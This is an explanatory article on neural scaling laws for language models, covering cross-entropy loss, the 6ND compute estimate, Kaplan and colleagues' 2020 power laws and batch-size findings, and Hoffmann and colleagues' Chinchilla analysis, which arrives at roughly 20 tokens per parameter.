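# Neural Scaling Laws and the Compute-Optimal Split Between Parameters and Training Data

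## What do scaling laws predict, and what budget do they divide?

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how a neural network's error falls as the network, its training data and its training compute grow. Researchers train many small models, record each one's error, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a model too expensive to train more than once. Most of this work concerns large language models, which learn by predicting text and are the networks behind chatbots.

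Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, write that before a large training run a developer must settle how good the result can be, how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more data, and which training settings to use. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, explain why the division matters. Developers often know in advance how many processors they have and for how long, and a large run is too expensive to redo if they choose badly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the scaling laws that guide this choice as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, useful as long as the architecture, data mixture, optimizer, tokenizer and test stay comparable.

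### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their tokenizer turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, counting repeated passages each time.

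The parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts in small steps to improve its predictions, and N is how many there are. Some of them form an embedding table, which converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers for the rest of the network to process. Whether N includes the table's parameters matters a great deal for small models. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, a two-layer network of width 128 has about 6.4 million parameters in its embedding table and only 390,000 elsewhere. In a 48-layer network of width 1,600, the table adds only about 5% to some 1.5 billion other parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N because this made the trends cleaner.

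At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the cross-entropy loss is the average over all positions:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and the unit is the nat. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms instead, which gives bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It shows that the sum is then the smallest number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, so better prediction is equivalent to better compression.

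A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2.0 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is e^−2, about 13.5%. If a model gives one correct token 50% and the next 3.7%, the ordinary average is about 27%, but the average loss is about 2.0 because loss rises steeply as the probability nears zero.

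Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information on another scale. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 7.4 tokens.

People disagree about how well this one number describes a finished AI system. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing models across companies and informing safety standards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomed the proposal but raised two objections: scores shift with the tokenizer and the dataset, and they cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic,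 makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much this omission matters. It compares the perplexities of 19 open-weight reasoning models, corrected for differences between tokenizers, with their scores on a general index of capability. Among models of equal perplexity, scores rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Loss therefore measures pretraining well but only partly captures the capability of the finished models people use.

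### What a training run costs

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication. For a dense transformer, the standard language-model design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires per token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the network multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth data, describes this for a single layer as two further calculations of the same size. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, so that the error signal can travel back to earlier layers,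 and the other finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters. Each takes two operations per parameter, so the total is six.

Transformers compare tokens with one another in an operation called attention, and the estimate omits the part of this work that involves no parameters. By the forward-pass formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of this omitted computation to the main term is the context length divided by 12 times the network's width. With their context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, this is about 5%, and they ignored it. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the same network would use about five times as much computation on this part of attention as on its parameters. The estimate also omits computation added to save memory. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a set-up that repeats the forward pass to avoid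 storing intermediate results, which raises the multiplier from 6 to 8.

### Power laws and floors

A power law has the form

L(x) = A / x^α

where x is the resource that grows (parameters, tokens or compute), A is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α log x, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why papers on scaling plot their results on axes where each step multiplies the value by ten: a power law shows up as a straight line, and a ruler is enough to extend it.

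The exponent α determines how much x must grow to reduce the loss L by a given factor. To halve L, x must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 2^20, or about a million, when α is 0.05. Language models have exponents closer to 0.05. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5%.

Such a line cannot continue forever, since it would eventually pass below any positive loss. Text is not fully predictable. Many sentences have several reasonable continuations, and no amount of training reveals which one the writer picked. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss E, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor:

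L(x) = E + A / x^α

Now only the part above the floor, L − E, follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. The loss itself bends and flattens.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the floor matters. Suppose the floor is 1.5 nats, the loss above the floor starts at 1.0, and the exponent is 0.5, so that every fourfold increase in x halves the excess. The total loss then falls from 2.5 to 2.0, 1.75 and 1.625. Someone who ignored the floor and calculated the exponent from each pair of neighbouring points would get 0.16, 0.10 and 0.05 instead of 0.5. Zhao also warns that an error in the estimated floor distorts the estimated exponent. Exponents from formulas with a floor are therefore not directly comparable to exponents from formulas without one. The main formulas of Kaplan and colleagues have no floor, although they noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero.

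### One budget, many models

Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed budget fixes only the product of parameters and tokens. Take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, which a machine performing 10^15 operations per second would complete in about 33 hours. By present standards this is a very small run. It pays for any combination in which N times D equals 2 × 10^19, including these:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
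|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 80 billion | 320 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 1.25 |

The allocation problem is to find the combination with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues write it as minimising L(N, D) over all pairs whose training cost equals C, and they model the loss with one term for each resource:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The term A / N^α is the penalty for using a finite network, which would fall short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. The term B / D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Further down the table, the first penalty shrinks and the second grows. At 250 million parameters, most of the extra text goes to a network too small to make full use of it, while at 4 billion the network has seen too little text to make use of its size. The sum of the two penalties is lowest somewhere in between,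 where shifting a little compute toward either parameters or data would not reduce it.

Researchers can look for that minimum directly by training models of many sizes with the same compute and plotting final loss against model size. The resulting isoFLOP curve is shaped like a valley. For almost exactly this budget, 1.21 × 10^20 FLOPs, Hoffmann and colleagues put the lowest point at 1 billion parameters and 20.2 billion tokens, the middle row of the table.

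It is harder to determine how the minimum moves as the budget grows, because large runs are too expensive to repeat. Researchers summarise this movement with an allocation exponent, a, where the best N grows as C^a. The best D must then grow as C^(1−a), since the product of N and D is proportional to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens grow equally fast, which is roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues found, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had allocated most of any new compute to parameters.

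"Compute-optimal" refers only to the compute used in training. Producing one token with a finished model of N parameters takes about 2N operations, so the 4-billion-parameter model in the table needs 16 times as much compute per token as the 250-million-parameter one. A company with many users may therefore sensibly choose a model smaller than the compute-optimal size.

### When the data are experience or judgements

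Reinforcement learning trains a network through trial and reward. The network represents a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability given what the agent has observed. Each step produces a transition, which consists of what the agent observed, what it did and what reward followed. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the model being trained. When the policy is a language model, a rollout is usually a whole response and each token is an action. On-policy methods learn from rollouts the current policy just produced, then discard them. Other methods store old transitions and replay them many times, so they can collect far fewer transitions than they process.

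For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, such as the score in a game. For others, such as writing a helpful answer, developers ask people or other models which of two responses is better and record each verdict as a preference label. They then use these labels to train a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of the judge, and use its scores as the reward. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a typical design, a transformer whose last layer outputs one number for the whole sequence. Preference data are scarcer than text because a page of text supplies hundreds of tokens to predict, while a label on two page-long responses supplies one comparison.

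Reusing the allocation formula with transitions or labels in place of tokens is difficult, partly because a reinforcement learner generates its own data. A text corpus stays the same whether a small or a large network trains on it, so an experimenter can vary N and D separately. In reinforcement learning, a larger network may act differently, reach different situations and therefore train on different transitions. Zheng and colleagues give this coupling as a reason to expect scaling laws different from those for text. The compute formula also changes. Their game-playing agents use convolutional networks, for which 6ND is the wrong count, so the researchers measure model size in operations per frame and multiply by the number of frames. A language model in reinforcement learning must generate its rollouts before learning from them, which adds at least another 2N operations per token.

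The other obstacle is that there may be no smooth loss to fit. An agent that earns points only for finishing a level can improve steadily at the early jumps while its return stays at zero, then rises suddenly. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language-model agents, counts return among the measures whose interpretation stays stable as resources grow, unlike scores on open-ended tasks. That may be right, but a measure can change abruptly even if its meaning is stable, and Zheng and colleagues argue that the size of rewards does not track learning progress continuously. In such cases, a straight line fitted to small runs predicts the result of a large run poorly.

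A reward model is trained as a classifier to predict which response a judge preferred, so it has its own cross-entropy loss. That loss measures agreement with judges on responses like those in the dataset. But the policy that later learns from the reward model's scores may produce quite different responses, and the developer cares about the quality of those.

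## What did Kaplan and colleagues find in 2020?

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and fitted formulas for how loss depends on parameters, data, training steps and compute. They advised putting most new compute into parameters, and developers built most of the largest language models that way for the next two years.

### The experiments

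Hestness, Narang and colleagues had already fitted such curves in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks on increasingly large subsets of a dataset in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Theoretical work had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the exponents for language models were only 0.06 to 0.09. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also looked for the model size that best fitted each amount of data. In language modelling, this size grew roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.7, so a model twice as large would need about 2.7 times as much data.

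The language models in the earlier work were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers instead and covered a much wider range of model sizes, from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained them on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, using anywhere from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion.

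Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, where a step is one update of the parameters. The optimizer averaged each update over a batch of text, usually 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That comes to 131 billion tokens per run, or almost six passes through the full dataset.

The shape of the network mattered little. When Kaplan and colleagues varied depth, width and the number of attention heads while holding N fixed, the loss changed by only a few percent. The loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Even a 3% difference matters, because by their own parameter law a network needs almost 50% more parameters to offset it. Still, this eightfold change in depth affected the loss less than halving the number of parameters would have, so it was reasonable to leave shape out of the formulas.

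### The fitted laws

Kaplan and colleagues write D for the number of tokens in the dataset, counting each token once however often the model sees it. Call that number U, for unique tokens, to keep it apart from D, the tokens a run processes. When only one resource is scarce, the loss follows these laws:

| Scarce resource | Fitted loss, in nats | Effect of doubling the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N (no embeddings) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% lower |
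| Unique tokens, U | (5.4 × 10^13 / U)^0.095 | 6% lower |
| Compute, C (in petaflop/s-days) | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% lower |

A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs. The compute law assumes that each model is the best size for its compute budget and is trained with small, efficient batches. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and vocabulary, so only the exponents might apply to other set-ups.

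In practice two resources usually run short together. For a network of limited size and a dataset of limited size, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N, U) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + U_c / U]^α_D

with α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. With unlimited text the U term vanishes and the parameter law remains, and with an unlimited network only the data law remains. In between, the formula describes overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training text that do not recur elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues stopped each of these runs when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, where a full pass took only 40 updates.

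When text is plentiful, the loss depends on model size and on how long training lasts:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S)^α_S

Here S is the number of steps, α_N is 0.077, α_S is 0.76, N_c is 6.5 × 10^13 and S_c is 2,100. The size term, (N_c / N)^α_N, is the loss the network would approach if training continued indefinitely. The training term, (S_c / S)^α_S, is the extra loss from stopping after S steps. For a billion-parameter network, the size term is 2.35 nats, while the training term is about 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000. The training term shrinks quickly with more steps, but the size term falls only slightly unless the network becomes many times larger.

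### The critical batch size

The compute used in a training run depends on the batch size as well as the number of steps. At each step, the optimizer uses a batch to estimate the gradient, which indicates how to change the parameters. The estimate is noisy because the batch is only a sample of the training data.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out the consequences. While batches are small, doubling the batch removes so much noise that training needs only about half as many steps, and the total computation barely changes. Once batches are so large that any two would give nearly the same gradient, doubling them again doubles the computation and saves almost no steps. For any target loss, they found

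(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

where S is the number of steps and E the number of examples processed. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach the target, using enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples, using tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. At that size both brackets equal 1, so a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of data. Developers accept this compromise because steps must happen one after another, while many chips can share the work of a single batch.

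Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size for two transformers and found that it depended on the loss and not directly on model size:

B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/α_B) tokens, with α_B = 0.21

This gives about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3 nats, and the figure doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. Most of their runs used one batch size of about half a million tokens, so they used these relations to correct each run. In L(N, S), S is the corrected minimum number of steps, S_min. The compute in their final fits is also a corrected minimum, C_min, the amount that would have reached the same loss with tiny batches.

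Newer measurements support part of this law. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models of 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters on about 3 billion tokens each. The critical batch size grew only as N^0.087, or about 20% for an eightfold larger model. It rose clearly when they instead trained one model for longer. Model size therefore has little direct effect, as Kaplan and colleagues thought. But a larger model reaches a lower loss on the same tokens, so a rule based on loss alone would have given a much bigger increase than 20%.

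In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in their training, using several batch sizes. In both models the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens, which is also hard to reconcile with a power law in the loss. They also tested the gradient noise scale, a popular shortcut that estimates the critical batch size from how much gradients vary between examples, and found that its estimates were several orders of magnitude too low. This error doesn't affect the law of Kaplan and colleagues, because they measured the critical batch size directly.

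### From the laws to the best split

Tokens processed equal batch size times steps, so training compute is C ≈ 6NBS. Suppose a developer has 1% more compute to spend. Spending it on parameters lowers the size term by 0.077% of its value, and spending it on steps lowers the training term by 0.76% of its value. At the best split the two gains are equal:

α_N × size term = α_S × training term

The training term should therefore be 0.077 / 0.76, or about 10%, of the size term. (The batch size drops out of this comparison. It depends only on the loss, and near the best split a small shift between parameters and steps leaves the loss unchanged.)

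This is why Kaplan and colleagues found it efficient to stop training well short of convergence. A developer who trains until the loss is 2% above its limit spends most of the run removing the last of a small training term, although a larger network would lower the much bigger size term. By the formula, a billion-parameter network reaches 2.39 nats, 2% above its limit, after about 118,000 steps. A network with 2.7 billion parameters reaches the same loss after about 15,000 steps, while still 10% above its own limit, and uses 65% less compute.

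The growth rates follow from the same balance. Because the two terms keep a fixed ratio, each is proportional to the total loss along the line of best splits. To lower the loss by 1%, parameters must then grow by about 1/α_N percent, batches by 1/α_B percent and steps by 1/α_S percent. Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so the percentages add up:

1/α_N + 1/α_B + 1/α_S ≈ 13.0 + 4.8 + 1.3 = 19.1

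Lowering loss by 1% takes about 19.1% more compute, so loss falls as C to the power −1/19.1, or about −0.052. The direct fit to the training runs gave −0.050. Growth in parameters accounts for 13.0 of the 19.1 percentage points, which gives an allocation exponent of 13.0 / 19.1 = 0.68. Parameters take the largest share because their exponent is the smallest, so they must grow the most for a given improvement in loss.

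| Quantity | Exponent derived from the laws | Exponent reported from the runs | Growth for ten times the compute (reported exponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 0.68 | 0.73 | 5.4 times |
| Batch size, B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.7 times |
| Steps, S | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.07 times |
| Tokens processed, D = B × S | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1.9 times |

Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens would go into larger batches, so the number of training steps would hardly change.

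The agreement between the two columns of exponents is weaker evidence than it looks. Only the 0.73 for parameters is a separate fit. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 0.24 for batch size by combining their batch-size law with their compute law. They got the 0.03 for training steps by subtracting the other two exponents from 1, although it matched a plot of their runs. Both columns also rest on the same training runs, and later studies found flaws in how those runs were set up, which would affect both columns. Most of the predicted growth in tokens comes from the batch-size law, which the newer measurements call into question.

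### Two rules about data

The paper contains two rules for how data should grow, and they are easy to confuse because both use the letter D.

One rule gives the amount of unique text needed to limit overfitting in models that train until their loss stops improving. In the formula for L(N, U), the penalty for having too little text depends only on the ratio of N^0.74 to U, where 0.74 is 0.076 / 0.103. To keep the penalty constant, unique text must grow as N^0.74, so a model eight times as large needs almost five times as much. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens would keep the penalty within the random variation between runs. For a billion parameters this is 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2.

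The other rule gives the number of tokens that a compute-efficient run processes before it stops early. This number grows as C^0.27. Since N grows as C^0.73, the number of tokens grows as N^0.37, so a model eight times as large should process only 2.2 times as many tokens.

The two rules eventually conflict, because the number of tokens a run processes grows too slowly to satisfy the overfitting rule, even if no text is repeated. Kaplan and colleagues calculated where the loss predicted by the compute law would drop below the lowest loss that the data law allows. The crossing point lay near 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, at a loss of about 1.7 nats, though the compute, parameter and token figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They concluded that their laws must fail at or before this point, and speculated that 1.7 nats might be roughly the entropy of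 text.

### The models built on this advice

OpenAI soon followed this advice in training GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that Kaplan and all nine of his coauthors also worked on. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, cite the scaling study as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. They also found that loss kept following the power law in compute, with only small deviations, over another two orders of magnitude. This strongly supported the trend, but it did not test how best to split compute between parameters and data. All eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million parameters upward, trained on 300 billion tokens, so the comparison could not show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done better than the largest one.

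Other labs trained their models on nearly the same number of tokens. In *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) at AI21 Labs took their learning rate and batch size from GPT-3 and partly imitated its training data. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained DeepMind's Gopher and five smaller models on 300 billion tokens each. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG) as the largest dense transformer to that date.

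| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs |

Rae and colleagues used 12.8% of the about 2.35 trillion tokens they had available, so a shortage of text does not explain the pattern. The token counts are also not quite equivalent. Jurassic-1's vocabulary is five times the size of GPT-3's and includes many whole phrases, so Lieber and colleagues could fit about 39% more text into the same number of tokens.

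Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the habit of training on about 300 billion tokens both to the scaling study and to the example of GPT-3. Developers seem to have followed the study's general advice to favour size, but largely copied GPT-3's token count. For GPT-3's compute budget, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives a model of about 310 billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens, assuming training at the critical batch size. GPT-3 was smaller than that and trained on more tokens. MT-NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. The formula gives 1.3 times as many tokens for that increase, but MT-NLG was trained on a tenth fewer.

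Training MT-NLG took about 9,900 petaflop/s-days of compute by the 6ND estimate, close to the amount at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their scaling laws to contradict each other.

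## How did Hoffmann and colleagues reach 20 tokens per parameter?

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that, as compute increases, parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. They found that the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, GPT-3, Gopher and the other large models of the time were several times too big for their training budgets. To test the claim, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and people now call the ratio the Chinchilla rule.

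### The training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues did more than 400 training runs, with models of about 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used 50 model designs and trained many of them several times, for different lengths. The text came from MassiveText, the collection of web pages, books, news and code that DeepMind had used for Gopher. No run used the whole collection even once. Because the text was nearly always new to the model, the smoothed training loss also served as an estimate of the loss on unseen text.

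Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues included embedding parameters in N. These make up more than a third of the parameters in the smallest model. The team also counted training operations in more detail than the formula 6ND, but the two counts differed by at most 10% for the models they checked.

Hoffmann and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak value. If the curve was more than 25% longer than the run, training stopped while the learning rate was still fairly high, and the final loss was clearly worse. They therefore matched the curve to the planned length of each run.

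### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the allocation exponent in three ways, partly from the same runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and plotted each run's loss against the compute spent so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss. These points form the lower envelope of the training curves, and each has a model size N and a token count D. Fitting straight lines to N and D against compute C on logarithmic axes gave both growing as C^0.50.

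All the winning points came from the last 15% of a run. This fits their earlier finding that a model partway through a long run has a higher loss than the same model would have if its learning-rate schedule had ended there.

**IsoFLOP curves.** The envelope relies on losses measured before runs had finished. For a more direct answer, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each one. At every budget, the loss formed a clear valley when plotted against the logarithm of model size. They fitted a parabola to each valley and took the model size at its lowest point as the optimum. They then fitted a straight line to the nine optimal sizes against compute, C, on logarithmic axes. The optimal model size, N, grew as C^0.49, and the optimal number of training tokens, D, grew as C^0.51.

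They repeated this procedure on two other datasets, with four budgets for each. The exponent for parameters was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 on code from GitHub. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, call the IsoFLOP method arguably the most widely adopted of the three and list Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users. They also show that its parabolas can bias the answer.

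**A formula for the whole loss surface.** The remaining method uses the final loss of every run from the other two, and fits the formula L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β to all of them at once. There are five constants to find. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the values that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss. They scored the errors with a Huber function, which squares small errors but lets large ones count only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate. A search of this kind can get stuck in a poor solution, and they started it from a grid of 4,500 different points. The result was

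L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Both exponents in the formula are well below 0.5, the value Hoffmann and colleagues cite from theory for simple two-layer networks and for an ideal training procedure. From this formula they derived allocation exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

All three exponents are far below the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. To see how much the exponents depended on particular training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated each analysis on 100 random selections of 80% of the data. The middle 80% of the results ranged from 0.488 to 0.502 for the envelope and from 0.462 to 0.534 for the IsoFLOP curves. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute should be used to train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as many tokens, instead of the 5.4 and 1.9 times that Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

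### The optimum in closed form

The formula for the loss surface has the advantage that the best split follows from it by algebra. Training compute is about 6ND, so a fixed budget C means D = C / 6N. Substituting this leaves a function of N alone:

L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

At the lowest point the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA / N^(α+1) + βB × (6 / C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N, and writing 1 / D^β for (6N / C)^β, gives

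αA / N^α = βB / D^β

As with the laws of Kaplan and colleagues, the best split is where a little more compute would help equally in either place. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C / 6)^a and D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(1−a)

with a = β / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)).

The exponent for parameters has β, the data exponent, in its numerator because the resource with the smaller loss exponent has to grow faster. In this fit β is smaller than α, so tokens should grow slightly faster than parameters.

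Dividing D by N gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D / N = (1 / G²) × (C / 6)^((α−β) / (α+β))

If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero, so a fixed rule like "20 tokens per parameter" can hold at every budget. Multiplying parameters and tokens by the same factor then shrinks both penalties equally, so they stay in balance. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the power is about 0.1, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by 25% for every tenfold increase in compute.

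If the exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant, but its value depends on the coefficients A and B. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that both exponents are one third. When they sorted the Chinchilla data into groups of similar compute, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.5, which is consistent with equal exponents. If both exponents are one third, the best ratio is (B / A)³, so a change of architecture or data that raised B by 10% relative to A would raise the ratio by about a third. We therefore have better reason to expect a constant ratio in other settings than to expect a ratio of 20.

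The published constants A and B are almost equal, so if the exponents α and β were also equal, the best ratio would be about one token per parameter. Nearly all of the fitted ratio comes from the small gap between α and β, because the formula raises the compute budget, an enormous number, to a power that depends on this gap. A slight error in either exponent can therefore change the ratio a lot.

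### Gopher's budget, worked through

DeepMind used about 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs to train Gopher, 192 times the largest IsoFLOP budget. All three methods require a long extrapolation to reach that much compute.

For the parametric formula, C / 6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the constants as printed, G is (138.2 / 115.0)^(1/0.62), or about 1.34. The exponent a is 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.452, and 9.6 × 10^22 raised to that power is about 2.4 × 10^10. Multiplying this by G gives 32 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues report 40 billion from the same formula.

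Rounding accounts for the difference. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, in comments in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. Those values do give about 40 billion. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that rounding β to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. A larger data penalty favours a smaller model trained on more text.

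| Method | Exponent a | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | about 61 billion | 1.6 trillion | 26 |
| Parametric formula, as reported | 0.46 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 60 |
| Parametric formula, printed constants | 0.45 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |

(The IsoFLOP row is an interpolation between budgets that they list.)

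Rounding does not explain the larger mismatch, between 40 billion parameters and more than 60 billion. The two estimates also differ more as models grow. In Hoffmann and colleagues' projections for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters, the envelope method gives between 20 and about 22 tokens per parameter throughout. The IsoFLOP ratio rises from 19 to 29, and the parametric formula's ratio rises from 23 to 143.

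Hoffmann and colleagues explained that the best model size falls slightly below a straight line as compute increases, and that the Huber function had treated many of the small runs as outliers. The formula would then mostly reflect the larger runs, which point to smaller models. Besiroglu and colleagues later found a fault in the fitting, and their refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

The number 20 therefore comes from the envelope and the IsoFLOP curves, and from the model that DeepMind then trained. The three methods gave estimates of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of that range for reasons of dataset size and computational efficiency, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is exactly 20 tokens per parameter.

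Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, call this the "20-to-1" heuristic. They found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15% from what the standard formula gives for its model designs. They refitted the loss formula using three ways of counting parameters and still got a ratio of about 20 each time.

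The ratio implied that developers should train on far more text than they were using. By the envelope estimate, a model the size of GPT-3 would be optimal only with 12 times GPT-3's compute budget, and it should train on 3.7 trillion tokens instead of the 300 billion GPT-3 used. A trillion-parameter model would need more than 10^26 FLOPs and about 21 trillion tokens.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

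Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as many tokens, using about the same amount of compute. It did better than Gopher on almost every test.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied language tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
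| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |

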